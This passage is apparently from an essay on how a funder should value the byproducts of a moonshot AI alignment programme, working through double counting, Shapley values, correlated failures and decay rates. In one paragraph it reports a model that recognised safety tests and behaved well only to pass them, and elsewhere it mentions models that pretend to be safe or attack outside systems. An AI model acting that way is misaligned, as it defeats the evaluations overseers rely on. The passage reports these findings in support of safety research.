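If the tool is worth 0.5 basis points, leaving it out makes the total 0.5 too low. A guess that is typically off by 0.2 would improve the total, but one typically off by 1.0 would make it worse. Estimates are therefore most useful for byproducts where there is some evidence of their value, such as the number of teams using a tool or the cost of training a researcher elsewhere, and least useful for concepts that have no users yet.

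A rough range may be enough even when a single figure would be misleading. Suppose that a sceptical funder and the programme's supporters agree on these limits:

| Byproduct | Low (basis points) | High (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Concepts | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained researchers | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Including the headline's 2.0, the whole programme is worth between 2.3 and 4.0. If it cost $14 million, the minimum value needed to justify it would be 2.1, so the funder could approve it without settling the argument about byproducts. If it cost $30 million, the minimum would be 4.5, and even the supporters' figures would fall short. A list of considerations would be the same in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

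At the actual cost of $20 million, the minimum of 3.0 falls inside the range, and the funder has to use judgement or find out more. The researchers account for nearly half of the uncertainty, so the most useful thing to investigate is what they would have done without the programme.

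## Whether byproducts are counted twice

Before investigating what the trained researchers would otherwise have done, a funder can check, without new evidence, whether the supporters' table counts any benefit more than once. Estimates like theirs can go wrong in four ways. The most obvious error changes the running example's total by only 1%, but another that is much easier to overlook changes it by about 20%.

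### Success already includes the byproducts

The supporters add 2.0 basis points for byproducts in every case, including the 2% of cases in which the programme succeeds. But the 100 basis points for success are the whole reduction in risk that a successful programme would bring. Once researchers have solved alignment, a tool for detecting misaligned behaviour has no further catastrophes to prevent. The byproducts therefore add value only when the programme fails:

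2% × 100 + 98% × 2.0 = 2.00 + 1.96 = 3.96

The correction is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the byproducts, which here is 0.04. It is small for almost any moonshot because success is unlikely, but it can be large for a modest project. A project with the same byproducts and a 50% chance of an outcome worth 4 basis points would seem to be worth 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 basis points. The correction is 50% × 2.0 = 1.0, so the project's real value is 3.0.

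Listing exclusive outcomes or using increments, as with the four-rung ladder, prevents this mistake. But the value for failure in the running example is still 2.0, the sum of three separate guesses, and that sum contains the bigger error.

### The same effect at several stages

Training people reduces existential risk only through the research they go on to do, and in the running example they will do much of that research with the programme's own tool and concepts. The supporters valued the researchers at 1.0 because they expected the researchers' later work to reduce risk by that much. They then valued the tool at 0.5, although it mostly helps the same researchers, and they did the same with the concepts.

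Suppose that 0.4 of the tool's 0.5 comes from helping the trained researchers and only 0.1 from helping other teams, and that the same is true of the concepts. The 0.8 of help to the trained researchers is already part of their 1.0. Counting only the research that finally reduces risk gives a smaller total:

| Final effect after the programme fails | Reduction in risk (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Research by the people it trained, using the tool and concepts | 1.0 |
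| Other teams' research, with help from the tool | 0.1 |
| Other teams' research, with help from the concepts | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 |

The byproducts are worth 1.2 together, compared with 2.0 when the supporters valued them separately. The estimate for the programme falls to

2% × 100 + 98% × 1.2 = 2.00 + 1.18 = 3.18

This is still above the minimum of 3.0, but only just.

Each of the supporters' three figures correctly measures how much value would be lost if only that byproduct were missing. Without the tool, the trained researchers would achieve 0.4 less and other teams 0.1 less, a total of 0.5. Without the researchers, all of their 1.0 would be lost, including the 0.4 they owe to the tool. Adding the figures therefore counts that 0.4 twice.

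Valuing each byproduct alone leads to the opposite error. The tool and the concepts would be worth 0.1 each, and the researchers, without either, would be worth 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. These values sum to 0.4, a third of the true value, because they leave out what the byproducts add in combination.

The errors are reversed for byproducts that can replace one another. If either of two tools could do the same job and reduce risk by 0.5, having both would still reduce it by 0.5. Adding the value each would have alone makes the pair seem worth 1.0, while valuing each by what would be lost by removing it and keeping the other makes each seem worth nothing.

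Economists know this problem from environmental policy. *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (Hoehn and Randall, 1985) describes how evaluators usually split a policy into parts, have separate teams value each part as if it were the only one, and add up the results. In an earlier study of air quality, Hoehn and Randall found that this method overstated the total benefit by about 35% and the benefits of particular parts by more than 400%. *Valuing the Multidimensional Impacts of Environmental Policy* (Hoehn, 1991) also reports significant substitution between environmental improvements in different regions.

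Hoehn and Randall show that, for policies of this kind, the errors in a long list accumulate rather than cancel out, so the sum overstates the benefits more consistently as the number of parts grows. One reason is that people have limited budgets. Someone who would pay $100 for any one of ten improvements may not be willing or able to pay $1,000 for all of them.

Existential risk has a similar limit, since nobody can prevent the same catastrophe twice, but it hardly matters for small reductions. If the total risk is 1,000 basis points and two byproducts each independently remove 0.5, their overlap is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.00025 basis points. A funder checking byproducts for double counting should therefore focus more on whether they contribute to the same research.

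Hoehn and Randall give two valid methods. An evaluator can value the whole policy in one step, or value its parts in sequence, assuming each time that the earlier parts are already in place. In the running example, a funder who starts with the tool gets 0.1 for it, 0.1 for the concepts and 1.0 for the researchers. Starting with the researchers gives 0.2 for them, then 0.5 for the tool and 0.5 for the concepts. Both sequences add up to 1.2, although the researchers are worth five times as much in the first.

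Perhaps nobody knows enough to value everything together. The engineer who knows which teams use the tool may not know what the trainees will do next. A causal diagram lets people with different knowledge divide the work. Arrows run from the programme to the tool, the concepts and the researchers, from those to the later research that depends on them, and from that research to lower risk. Only the final effects are given a value. The engineer can then estimate how much faster a team works with the tool without having to value the tool itself.

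A diagram helps prevent double counting only if its arrows show how the byproducts affect one another. For example, another team might adopt the tool because it has hired one of the trained researchers. If the diagram omits that connection, the same research may be counted once as the researcher's work and again as the other team's. Some published models also include a multiplier for the extra researchers that a programme attracts, and it needs an arrow for the same reason.

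### Successes that other people finish

The 2% in the running example is also ambiguous. An expert asked "What is the chance that this approach will work?" might count cases in which the programme fails but another group later completes the work using its tool and concepts. The question "What is the chance that this team will reach its goal by the end of the grant?" excludes those cases.

Suppose the expert's 2% consists of 1.6% for the team itself and 0.4% for later groups using its byproducts. The second possibility is worth 0.4% × 100 = 0.4 basis points. If the 1.2 for byproducts already includes the chance that they will lead somebody else to a solution, the correct estimate is

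1.6% × 100 + 98.4% × 1.2 = 1.60 + 1.18 = 2.78

This is below the funder's minimum, so the ambiguity in one short question would be enough to change the decision. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty creates the same overlap.

To avoid double counting, a funder could ask separately for the probability that the team will solve the problem itself and the probability that someone else will solve it using the team's byproducts. The second probability can count towards either the headline estimate or the value of the byproducts, but not both. The funder also needs to know how likely other groups would be to succeed without the programme's help, because the programme should get credit only for the increase.

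One drawback of explicit questions is that naming more paths to success can lead people to give a higher total, as the experiments on unpacking suggest. It may be safer to ask the expert for the overall chance first and then ask them to divide it. Better wording only ensures that the expert and the funder mean the same thing, and it cannot make anyone a good judge of the difference between 1.6% and 2%.

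In the running example, the 2% covers only the programme's own success, so the estimate stays at 3.18.

### Later work and its costs

The last error also inflates the estimate, but by leaving out a cost rather than counting a benefit twice. The trained researchers will need salaries and computing power for their later work. If another funder pays for these, the estimate in the running example includes the benefit of that work, but the cost stays at $20 million.

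Charity evaluators face this problem when one organisation's spending leads another to spend more, which they call leverage. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills", causing a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Dividing the charity's spending by the lives saved gives $5 per life, but this treats the government's money as free.

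GiveWell has tried three ways of including that money. In 2011, it counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 per life. This is too harsh if the government would have achieved less with the money elsewhere. Suppose it would have saved only 250 lives. GiveWell's method from 2014 to 2016 would discount the government's spending by 50%, because its alternative use was half as effective, giving $7.50 per life. GiveWell now counts only the charity's costs but subtracts the 250 lives from the benefit, so the charity's $5,000 saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each.

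To apply the current method to the running example, suppose that other funders spend $2 million on the trained researchers' later work, and that they could otherwise have reduced risk by 0.15 basis points per million dollars. Their money would have reduced risk by 0.3 basis points elsewhere, so the byproducts add only 0.9, and the programme's estimate becomes 2.00 + 98% × 0.9 = 2.88. About $1.2 million of such spending is enough to lower the estimate to the minimum of 3.0.

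The amount to subtract depends on what the other funders would have done, which is hard to know. If they would have spent the money on something useless, the funder should subtract nothing. GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that an additional programme of preventive malaria drugs would go unfunded without the charity Malaria Consortium, but only a 40% chance that an additional distribution of bednets would go unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation. It admitted that adjustments based on these estimates involved more guesswork than most of its analysis. The adjustments doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of one deworming charity, compared with counting all costs equally, and reduced that of the Against Malaria Foundation by a fifth.

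GiveWell still thinks the guesses are worth making. It told a reader that it needs a single best guess, such as 20%, to decide on a grant, and that it also publishes a 25th to 75th percentile range to show the uncertainty (GiveWell, 2024). A funder of alignment research could give a best guess and a range for the later cost of using each byproduct. For the running example, suppose the supporters had already subtracted those costs, so the byproducts are still worth 1.2 and the programme 3.18.

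### Shapley values

People who want to avoid double counting sometimes recommend Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who produced it. The method considers every order in which the contributors could have joined, calculates how much each one adds on joining, and takes the average. For the running example's byproducts, the calculation is:

| Order of joining | Tool | Concepts | Researchers |
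|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, concepts, researchers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Concepts, tool, researchers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool, researchers, concepts | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Concepts, researchers, tool | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Researchers, tool, concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Researchers, concepts, tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The averages, like the figures in every row, add up to 1.2 because the value of all three byproducts together was an input to the calculation. If the supporters had wrongly put that value at 2.0, the shares would have added up to 2.0, so Shapley values can't be used to find the total. The calculation also needs a value for every smaller combination, such as the tool and the researchers without the concepts. Three byproducts have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so calculating Shapley values takes more information than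 estimating the total.

The shares also depend on how we divide the list. Suppose the tool consists of two programs, neither of which works without the other. Listing them separately raises their combined share from 0.30 to 0.37 and lowers the researchers' share from 0.60 to 0.53, although the programme hasn't changed. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a similar example in which a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

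Sempere still prefers Shapley values to counting each contributor's full effect. In one of the essay's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, since the project needs them both. They then choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value of each person's contribution to the joint project is 7.5, which makes the separate projects look better.

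Alice and Bob could reach the same conclusion by comparing the two totals, without dividing credit. Shapley values can also mislead someone whose partner has already acted. Once Bob has paid his half and can't get it back, Alice's $1,000 will produce 15 units if she completes the joint project and 10 if she doesn't. She should complete it, even though her Shapley value is still 7.5.

The same problem arises with duplicated research. Sempere points out that Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so removing either of them would have made no difference, and that the Shapley method gives each half the credit. This seems a fair way to divide credit for past work. But if a funder knows that another laboratory will build the same tool just as soon and just as well, paying for a second one has no marginal value, and a Shapley value of half the tool's benefit would overstate the grant's value.

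Shapley values are more useful after the money has been spent. If three foundations share the cost of a programme and each reports the programme's whole benefit, anyone adding up their reports will count that benefit three times. Using Shapley values to divide the credit prevents this, but it does not help a foundation decide whether to contribute.

### Checking the total from the top down

All of these remedies start with a list of benefits and try to remove the overlaps. Another approach is to measure the benefit of an entire field without listing individual benefits. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) does this for research and development in the United States.

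They imagine that the country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. The economy would reach every later level of productivity one year late. The country would save a year's research spending, which is about 2.7% of national income, but future income would always be about 1.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a permanent loss of 1.8% is equivalent to losing 1.8 / 5 = 36% of one year's income. The average return on research is therefore

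(g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

where g is the growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate, and x/y the share of national income spent on research. Each dollar of research produces about $13 of benefit.

This simple calculation is useful because the indirect effects of research are hard to list. Companies copy one another's inventions, take customers from rivals and duplicate experiments, and a discovery such as the structure of DNA can lead to new industries decades later. National income already reflects all of this, so nobody has to estimate each effect. For example, if a company grows only by taking sales from a competitor, the gain and the loss cancel out. Total research spending also includes failed projects, whereas case studies tend to describe successful inventions.

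The calculation can still contain the fourth error. A better microchip is no use until somebody builds it into a computer, which also costs money. When Jones and Summers add the country's net private investment to the cost of research, the return falls from $13.3 to $5.3 per dollar. When they include all the investment needed to keep capital growing in line with income, it falls to $4.0. Leaving out the cost of later work can therefore more than triple an estimate.

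If research takes 20 years to pay off, the original estimate of $13.3 falls to $4.9. Including longer lives, or correcting for official statistics that understate the value of new products, raises the estimate. Jones and Summers consider about $5 conservative and think $10 or even $20 is possible.

These are average returns, and a funder needs to know the return on additional spending. Jones and Summers estimate that additional spending returns between $3.7 and $11.4 per dollar, depending partly on whether today's discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Their method does not show which kinds of research have the highest returns, so it could not be used to value a particular programme's tool. It can show that a set of estimates is too high as a whole. If supporters of research projects across the economy claimed an average return of $100 per dollar, they would almost certainly be counting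 some benefits more than once or leaving out costs.

Nothing as good is available for alignment. Statisticians measure national income every year, but nobody can observe how much existential risk alignment research has removed. The field is also too young to have a long record of spending and results. A funder can still compare the claims for individual programmes with the total risk there is to remove.

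Coefficient Giving was projected to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. If all of it reduced risk at the supporters' original rate of 0.2 basis points per million dollars, it would remove 200 basis points of risk in a year. That is a fifth of the total if existential risk from AI is 10%, and twice the total if the risk is 1%. The running example's figures are invented, so this is not evidence against any real programme. But a funder who gets a similar result from real estimates should look for overlaps, or have a good explanation for why these programmes are so much better than average.

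This check gives only an upper limit, which depends on a guess about the total risk. A more precise check might be possible for something researchers can measure, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that safety teams find in test models. Comparing the whole field's improvement on this measure with its total spending would include failed projects and count each improvement once, no matter how many tools, concepts and people contributed to it. The funder would still have to judge how much finding more faults reduces existential risk.

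## Whether byproducts keep their value when the programme fails

The running example's 3.18 basis points include 1.2 for byproducts in every case where the programme fails. The supporters reached that 1.2 by averaging two kinds of failure. If the programme's main idea is sound but the researchers don't finish the work, the byproducts reduce risk by 2.0 basis points, because other people can take the idea further. If the idea is unsound, they reduce it by only 0.4. The supporters gave the two failures equal weight, although an unsound idea is much more likely:

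| What happens | Probability | Reduction in risk (basis points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme succeeds | 2% | 100 | 2.00 |
| A sound idea is left unfinished | 18% | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| The idea is unsound | 80% | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.68 |

The byproducts contribute 0.68 instead of 1.18, which lowers the estimate from 3.18 to 2.68, below the funder's minimum of 3.0. (The 2.0 for an unfinished idea already excludes overlaps between byproducts, so it matches the supporters' original total only by coincidence.) The estimate would return to 3.0 if the chance of a sound but unfinished idea were 38% instead of 18%, or if the byproducts of an unsound idea were worth 0.8 instead of 0.4.

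### Why an average world gives the wrong answer

The supporters' mistake is an example of a general rule about multiplying uncertain quantities. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the averages of X and Y gives the average of XY only if the covariance is zero.

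A separate project has an even chance of success. Its tool would be worth 3 basis points if the approach worked and 1 if it didn't, an average of 2. Multiplying the chance of failure by the tool's average value gives 50% × 2 = 1.0. But, as before, the tool counts only after a failure, when it is worth 1, so the right answer is 50% × 1 = 0.5. If X is 1 when the project fails and 0 when it succeeds, and Y is the value of the tool, the covariance of X and Y is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

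This error is small for a moonshot, because the programme fails in nearly every possible world. With a 2% chance of success, the same tool would seem to be worth 1.02 basis points instead of 0.98. Treating all failures alike is a much more serious mistake, and the same identity accounts for the whole correction to the running example. For each of the two failures, let X be its probability and Y the value of the byproducts. X averages 49% and Y averages 1.2, so the product of the averages is 0.588. The true average of XY is (0.36 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.34, so the covariance is about −0.25. The total error over both failures is twice the size of that, or about 0.50.

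The wording of a funder's question can affect whether people value a byproduct as if the programme had succeeded. An engineer asked "What is this tool worth?" will probably picture several teams using it, which is most likely if the approach is doing well. A better question is "If the programme had closed because its main idea didn't work, who would still be using the tool, and for what?"

### Four reasons for failure

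The answer depends on why the programme closed. Compared with their average value over all failures, the byproducts would probably change as follows:

| Reason for failure | Tool | Concepts | Trained researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea was wrong | Lower, unless it has uses unrelated to the idea | Much lower | Lower if their skills are narrow, higher if they are general |
| Time or money ran out | Higher | Higher | Higher if somebody pays them to continue |
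| Another approach got there first | Lower | Lower | Lower, unless they can help with the rival approach |
| The problem was much harder than expected | Slightly higher | Higher if they describe the difficulty well | Higher, because much work remains |

Byproducts keep the most value when a programme fails for lack of money, because that kind of failure does not show that the research was misguided. If the programme fails because advanced AI arrives before the research is finished, a tool that already works may still help, but trainees who needed another five years to become productive will not have that time.

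If a rival overtakes the programme by solving alignment, even excellent byproducts can become worthless. If the rival has only found a better way to inspect neural networks, the programme's tool loses its users, but its researchers may be able to switch to the new method. A problem that proves much harder than expected has nearly the opposite effect, because the field will need people and ideas for longer. The running example leaves out the possibility of being overtaken, and it treats a problem that was too hard as a sound idea left unfinished.

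In interpretability research, sparse autoencoders lost value because a hope behind them was mostly wrong. A sparse autoencoder separates a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can try to understand. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on these tools, hoping that they might make any part of a network's activity interpretable. The team predicted that classifiers built with them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Tests of using them to make models forget information were also disappointing. The tools kept some value because they were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, but the team gave them lower priority because they no longer justified so much investment.

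### How well skills transfer

In the running example, researchers account for most of the byproducts' value, so a funder needs to know how useful they would be after leaving a failed approach. Evidence from other sciences suggests that researchers do less well after changing direction. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work, and found that the impact of their new work fell steeply the further they moved. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. According to Nature Asia, papers written after a large change of direction were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%.

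The same penalty appeared in research on COVID-19. Papers on the pandemic generally had more impact than other work because demand for information was so high, but they had less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier research. Researchers from a failed alignment programme might similarly do valuable work on an urgent safety problem, though less valuable than the work of people who already specialised in it.

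People who change direction early in their careers also face a penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who were changing disciplines were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, although the evidence is only suggestive. A moonshot could make its trainees more employable after a failure by having them work with researchers outside the programme.

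Narrow training also has advantages while a programme lasts. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, an increase of one standard deviation in a researcher's specialization was associated with about 26% more citations per paper. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers but never became negative. If this also applies to alignment, the training that makes a programme more productive may also lose the most value when the idea proves unsound.

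All three studies measure careers and citations rather than reductions in risk, and most of the people in them chose to change research areas. The size of the change also matters a great deal. Someone who leaves one kind of interpretability for another area of AI safety makes a much smaller change than a physicist who starts working on viruses.

### When failure makes people more valuable

The Google DeepMind team's experience supports the opposite view, that general skills can be worth most when the original plan fails. The team was disappointed with its progress on reverse-engineering, but Smith and colleagues report that its skills, tools and research taste transferred well to neglected safety problems. They mention experience with forming and testing hypotheses, explaining strange behaviour in depth, and changing what happens inside a model.

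Their main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and unexpectedly found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers' ability to work with a model's internals was therefore more useful here than sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent so much effort.

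A programme can keep talented people working on an approach that will never succeed. Ending it frees them for something better, which would reverse the pattern in the running example. Suppose the byproducts were worth 0.4 when a sound idea was left unfinished, because the researchers kept trying to finish it, and 2.0 when the idea was clearly unsound, because they moved to more useful work. The simple average would still be 1.2, but the programme's estimate would be

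2.00 + 18% × 0.4 + 80% × 2.0 = 3.67

This is well above the funder's minimum. The sign of the covariance therefore determines whether the programme gets the money.

However, funders should be careful about using general skills to justify a moonshot, because researchers can learn to design good experiments in many places, including less speculative programmes. Fewer places teach specialised skills, but those are less useful once the approach has failed. The team in the Google DeepMind case also stayed together at a rich company with many other safety problems to work on, whereas researchers at a small nonprofit that closes may leave the field.

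### Simulations that assume independence

A funder can make the same mistake with a computer model that draws thousands of random values. In 2023, Rethink Priorities warned about this when it released a model for comparing charitable projects. The model draws its inputs independently. Rethink Priorities thinks some of them are probably related, and derives a few from one another for this reason, but does not try to capture most of the relationships.

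Rethink Priorities also warned that missing correlations could be decisive. Efforts to reduce existential risk might sometimes backfire and cause extinction, which would do the most harm if humanity would otherwise have spread quickly through space. If backfiring were more likely in those futures, the expected value of the work could change from positive to hugely negative. Rethink Priorities had no particular reason to believe in this correlation, and thought that assuming independence might be the best available option without a specific proposal.

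Correlations matter so much in such models because the rare, very large values contribute much of the average. If two quantities have lognormal distributions, the average of their product is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] × e^(ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their logarithms and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms. With both standard deviations at 1.96, the spread used earlier for a programme's useful results, a modest correlation of 0.3 makes the true average 3.2 times the product of the averages. A correlation of −0.3 makes it about a third as large.

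Drawing more samples does not correct the error. In the running example, a simulation that chose between 2.0 and 0.4 by coin toss, regardless of why the programme failed, would converge on the wrong total of 3.18. The simulation should first draw the reason for failure, then draw the value of the byproducts from a distribution that suits that reason. Everyone agrees that an unsound idea makes its concepts less useful, so the supporters can propose a specific correlation and have no excuse for assuming independence.

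### When the solution is needed early

A byproduct's value also depends on when the world needs a solution. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that extra safety work counts for more in scenarios where human-level AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. Only today's researchers can prepare for an early arrival, whereas people who join the field later can also help prepare for a late one.

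The argument compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. The value of extra work on either scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. If a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, that chance is roughly n/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline and n is how relevant today's work will be. Work aimed at an early scenario may be more relevant because researchers can see more clearly what the systems will look like. Dividing the value for the early scenario, S, by the value for the later one, L, gives

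v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| All work before the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

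The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is much less likely. But the estimates vary too much for the 3.3 to be reliable, since multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

Another version of the model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so a field made 1% larger now stays 1% larger. The value ratio is then the probability ratio times the ratio of work done so far, or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two versions and concludes that work for later scenarios is useful mainly because it brings in attention and people.

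This suggests weighting byproducts differently. A tool that safety teams can use immediately is worth more if AI arrives early, while trained researchers who will go on to teach others are worth more if it arrives late. A moonshot is also more likely to run out of time if AI arrives early. A funder makes the same error as the supporters by valuing trainees for the careers they would have if AI came late, then counting that value in worlds where it comes early.

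The argument has probably changed less than the probabilities. In 2015, "early" meant before 2035. Smith and colleagues now give extra weight to work that would pay off within two to five years, because they take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by then. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the ratio would be 15 in the first version and 3 in the second, so both would favour work for the early scenario.

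### Anthropic's three scenarios

How difficult alignment turns out to be affects byproducts too. In its 2023 division into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic gave its research a different purpose in each. The company wanted to develop better techniques for making AI safe, and better ways of finding out how safe a system is:

| Scenario | Main purpose of the research | Better techniques | Better tests |
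|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Bring the benefits of AI sooner and reduce near-term harms | Help developers train useful systems | Show that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Identify the dangers and spread safe training methods | May prevent a catastrophe | Keep the remaining risk low |
| Pessimistic | Gather evidence that AI can't be made safe and raise the alarm | Fail, which is itself evidence | Convince other people of the danger |

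In the easier intermediate cases, Anthropic expected to make progress by improving existing methods, such as training a model with feedback based on written principles. In the harder ones, it thought reverse-engineering neural networks might be the best option, and called this a "big, risky bet". If the situation was close to the pessimistic case, the company might put its efforts into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

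A test for hidden misalignment is a good byproduct for a programme that may fail because, unlike a new training technique, it remains useful even if every technique for fixing the problem fails. Such a test is also valuable because a model that passes every ordinary test could be either safe or very good at pretending to be safe. Anthropic thought that interpretability might tell these cases apart and that other approaches almost certainly could not.

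Anthropic said it would change its priorities as it learned which scenario it was in, and its interpretability team has since moved towards immediate safety work. Lindsey gives two practical reasons for this. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their output may miss misbehaviour. The company also needs to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking". Changes in AI created new uses for skills the team had developed for a more ambitious goal.

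Senior researchers at Anthropic still disagree about the scenarios. Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that the problem could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that there is little evidence against this. People can still check the behaviour of current models directly, so success with them tests only the easy part of the problem. Hubinger has lowered the estimated chance that initial training on text alone will produce a dangerous model from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger is more worried about training on long tasks that reward the pursuit of power, and put that risk at 20–25% in early 2024. Companies have done little of this training so far.

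Jan Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). According to Leike, simple changes to training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and the main task is to build an AI that can do alignment research as well as people. But Leike agrees that nobody has solved the problem of supervising systems whose actions people cannot understand.

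Such disagreements can change a byproduct's estimated value considerably. Suppose a test for hidden misalignment would reduce risk by 0.1 basis points in an optimistic scenario, 1.0 in an intermediate one and 0.6 in a pessimistic one. A funder who assigns these scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would value the test at 0.42 basis points, while one who assigns 20%, 50% and 30% would value it at 0.70.

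Both funders should use the probabilities they would assign after the programme failed. For a moonshot, failure alone hardly changes these. For example, if the intermediate scenario has a 50% probability, and a programme has a 4% chance of success in that scenario and none in any other, its failure lowers the scenario's probability only to 49%.

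## How quickly byproducts go out of date

The running example's 0.68 basis points for byproducts assume that people use them while they are new. But the catastrophe they might help to prevent could be years away, and AI systems and research methods will have changed by then. The decay rate is the share of its value that a byproduct loses each year to such changes. A byproduct that starts with value V and decays at rate d is worth this much after t years:

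V × (1 − d)^t

If the running example's byproducts lose 20% of their value a year and are needed three years after the programme ends, they keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of their value. Their contribution falls to 0.35 basis points, and the estimate for the programme falls from 2.68 to 2.35 basis points. The headline's 2.0 stays the same because the 100 basis points are already what a solution would achieve when the world needs it.

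| Yearly decay | Share left after three years | Byproducts (basis points) | Whole programme (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.68 | 2.68 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 15% | 61% | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.23 | 2.23 |
| 40% | 22% | 0.15 | 2.15 |

The programme was already below its minimum of 3.0, so no decay rate changes that decision. If it cost $16 million, though, its minimum would be only 2.4, and the funder would approve it at a decay rate of 15% and reject it at 20%.

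The estimate also depends on when other teams use the byproducts. If they used them evenly over the first three years, at 100%, 80% and 64% of their original value, the average would be 81% and the programme's estimate would be 2.55.

### The research discount rate

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, uses a different 20% figure in its cost-effectiveness models of programmes for students and professionals. In these models, a year of research that begins next year is worth 20% less than one that begins today. At this research discount rate, one research year now is worth about six that begin in eight years, since 1/0.8⁸ is 6.0. An American student halfway through college would take roughly eight years to finish a doctorate.

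The discount applies because young fields are neglected. New areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early can strongly influence how many others join and what they work on. The Center suggests that if interpretability research had begun a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers now. It also considers an annual discount rate of 30% plausible, which would make one research year now worth 17 in eight years.

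Decay has the opposite effect, because it lowers the value of work that researchers finish long before anyone needs it. Suppose the need comes T years from now and a team does the research t years from now. With a research discount rate of r and a decay rate of d, the value of the work is proportional to

(1 − r)^t × (1 − d)^(T − t)

If both rates are 20%, the team's timing makes no difference. If decay rises to 40% while the other rate stays at 20%, and the need is three years away, research done today keeps only 22% of its value, while research done just before the need arises counts for 51%. The team should then wait, unless the work would take too long to finish in time.

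The Center's rate mostly reflects the people early work attracts and the direction it sets for them. A funder who uses this rate and also adds a separate row for newly attracted researchers would count them twice.

Some people would reverse the sign of the discount, because they think the most useful safety research needs models and concepts that don't exist yet. Someone who considers research 20% more valuable for each year of delay would value a research year today at 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The Center answers that language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, so studying them should teach researchers something about their successors.

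### Near-sightedness

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a broader reason for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. People see distant threats less clearly than near ones, which Ord calls near-sightedness. Someone might spend ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe and then discover that another risk was more serious, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later.

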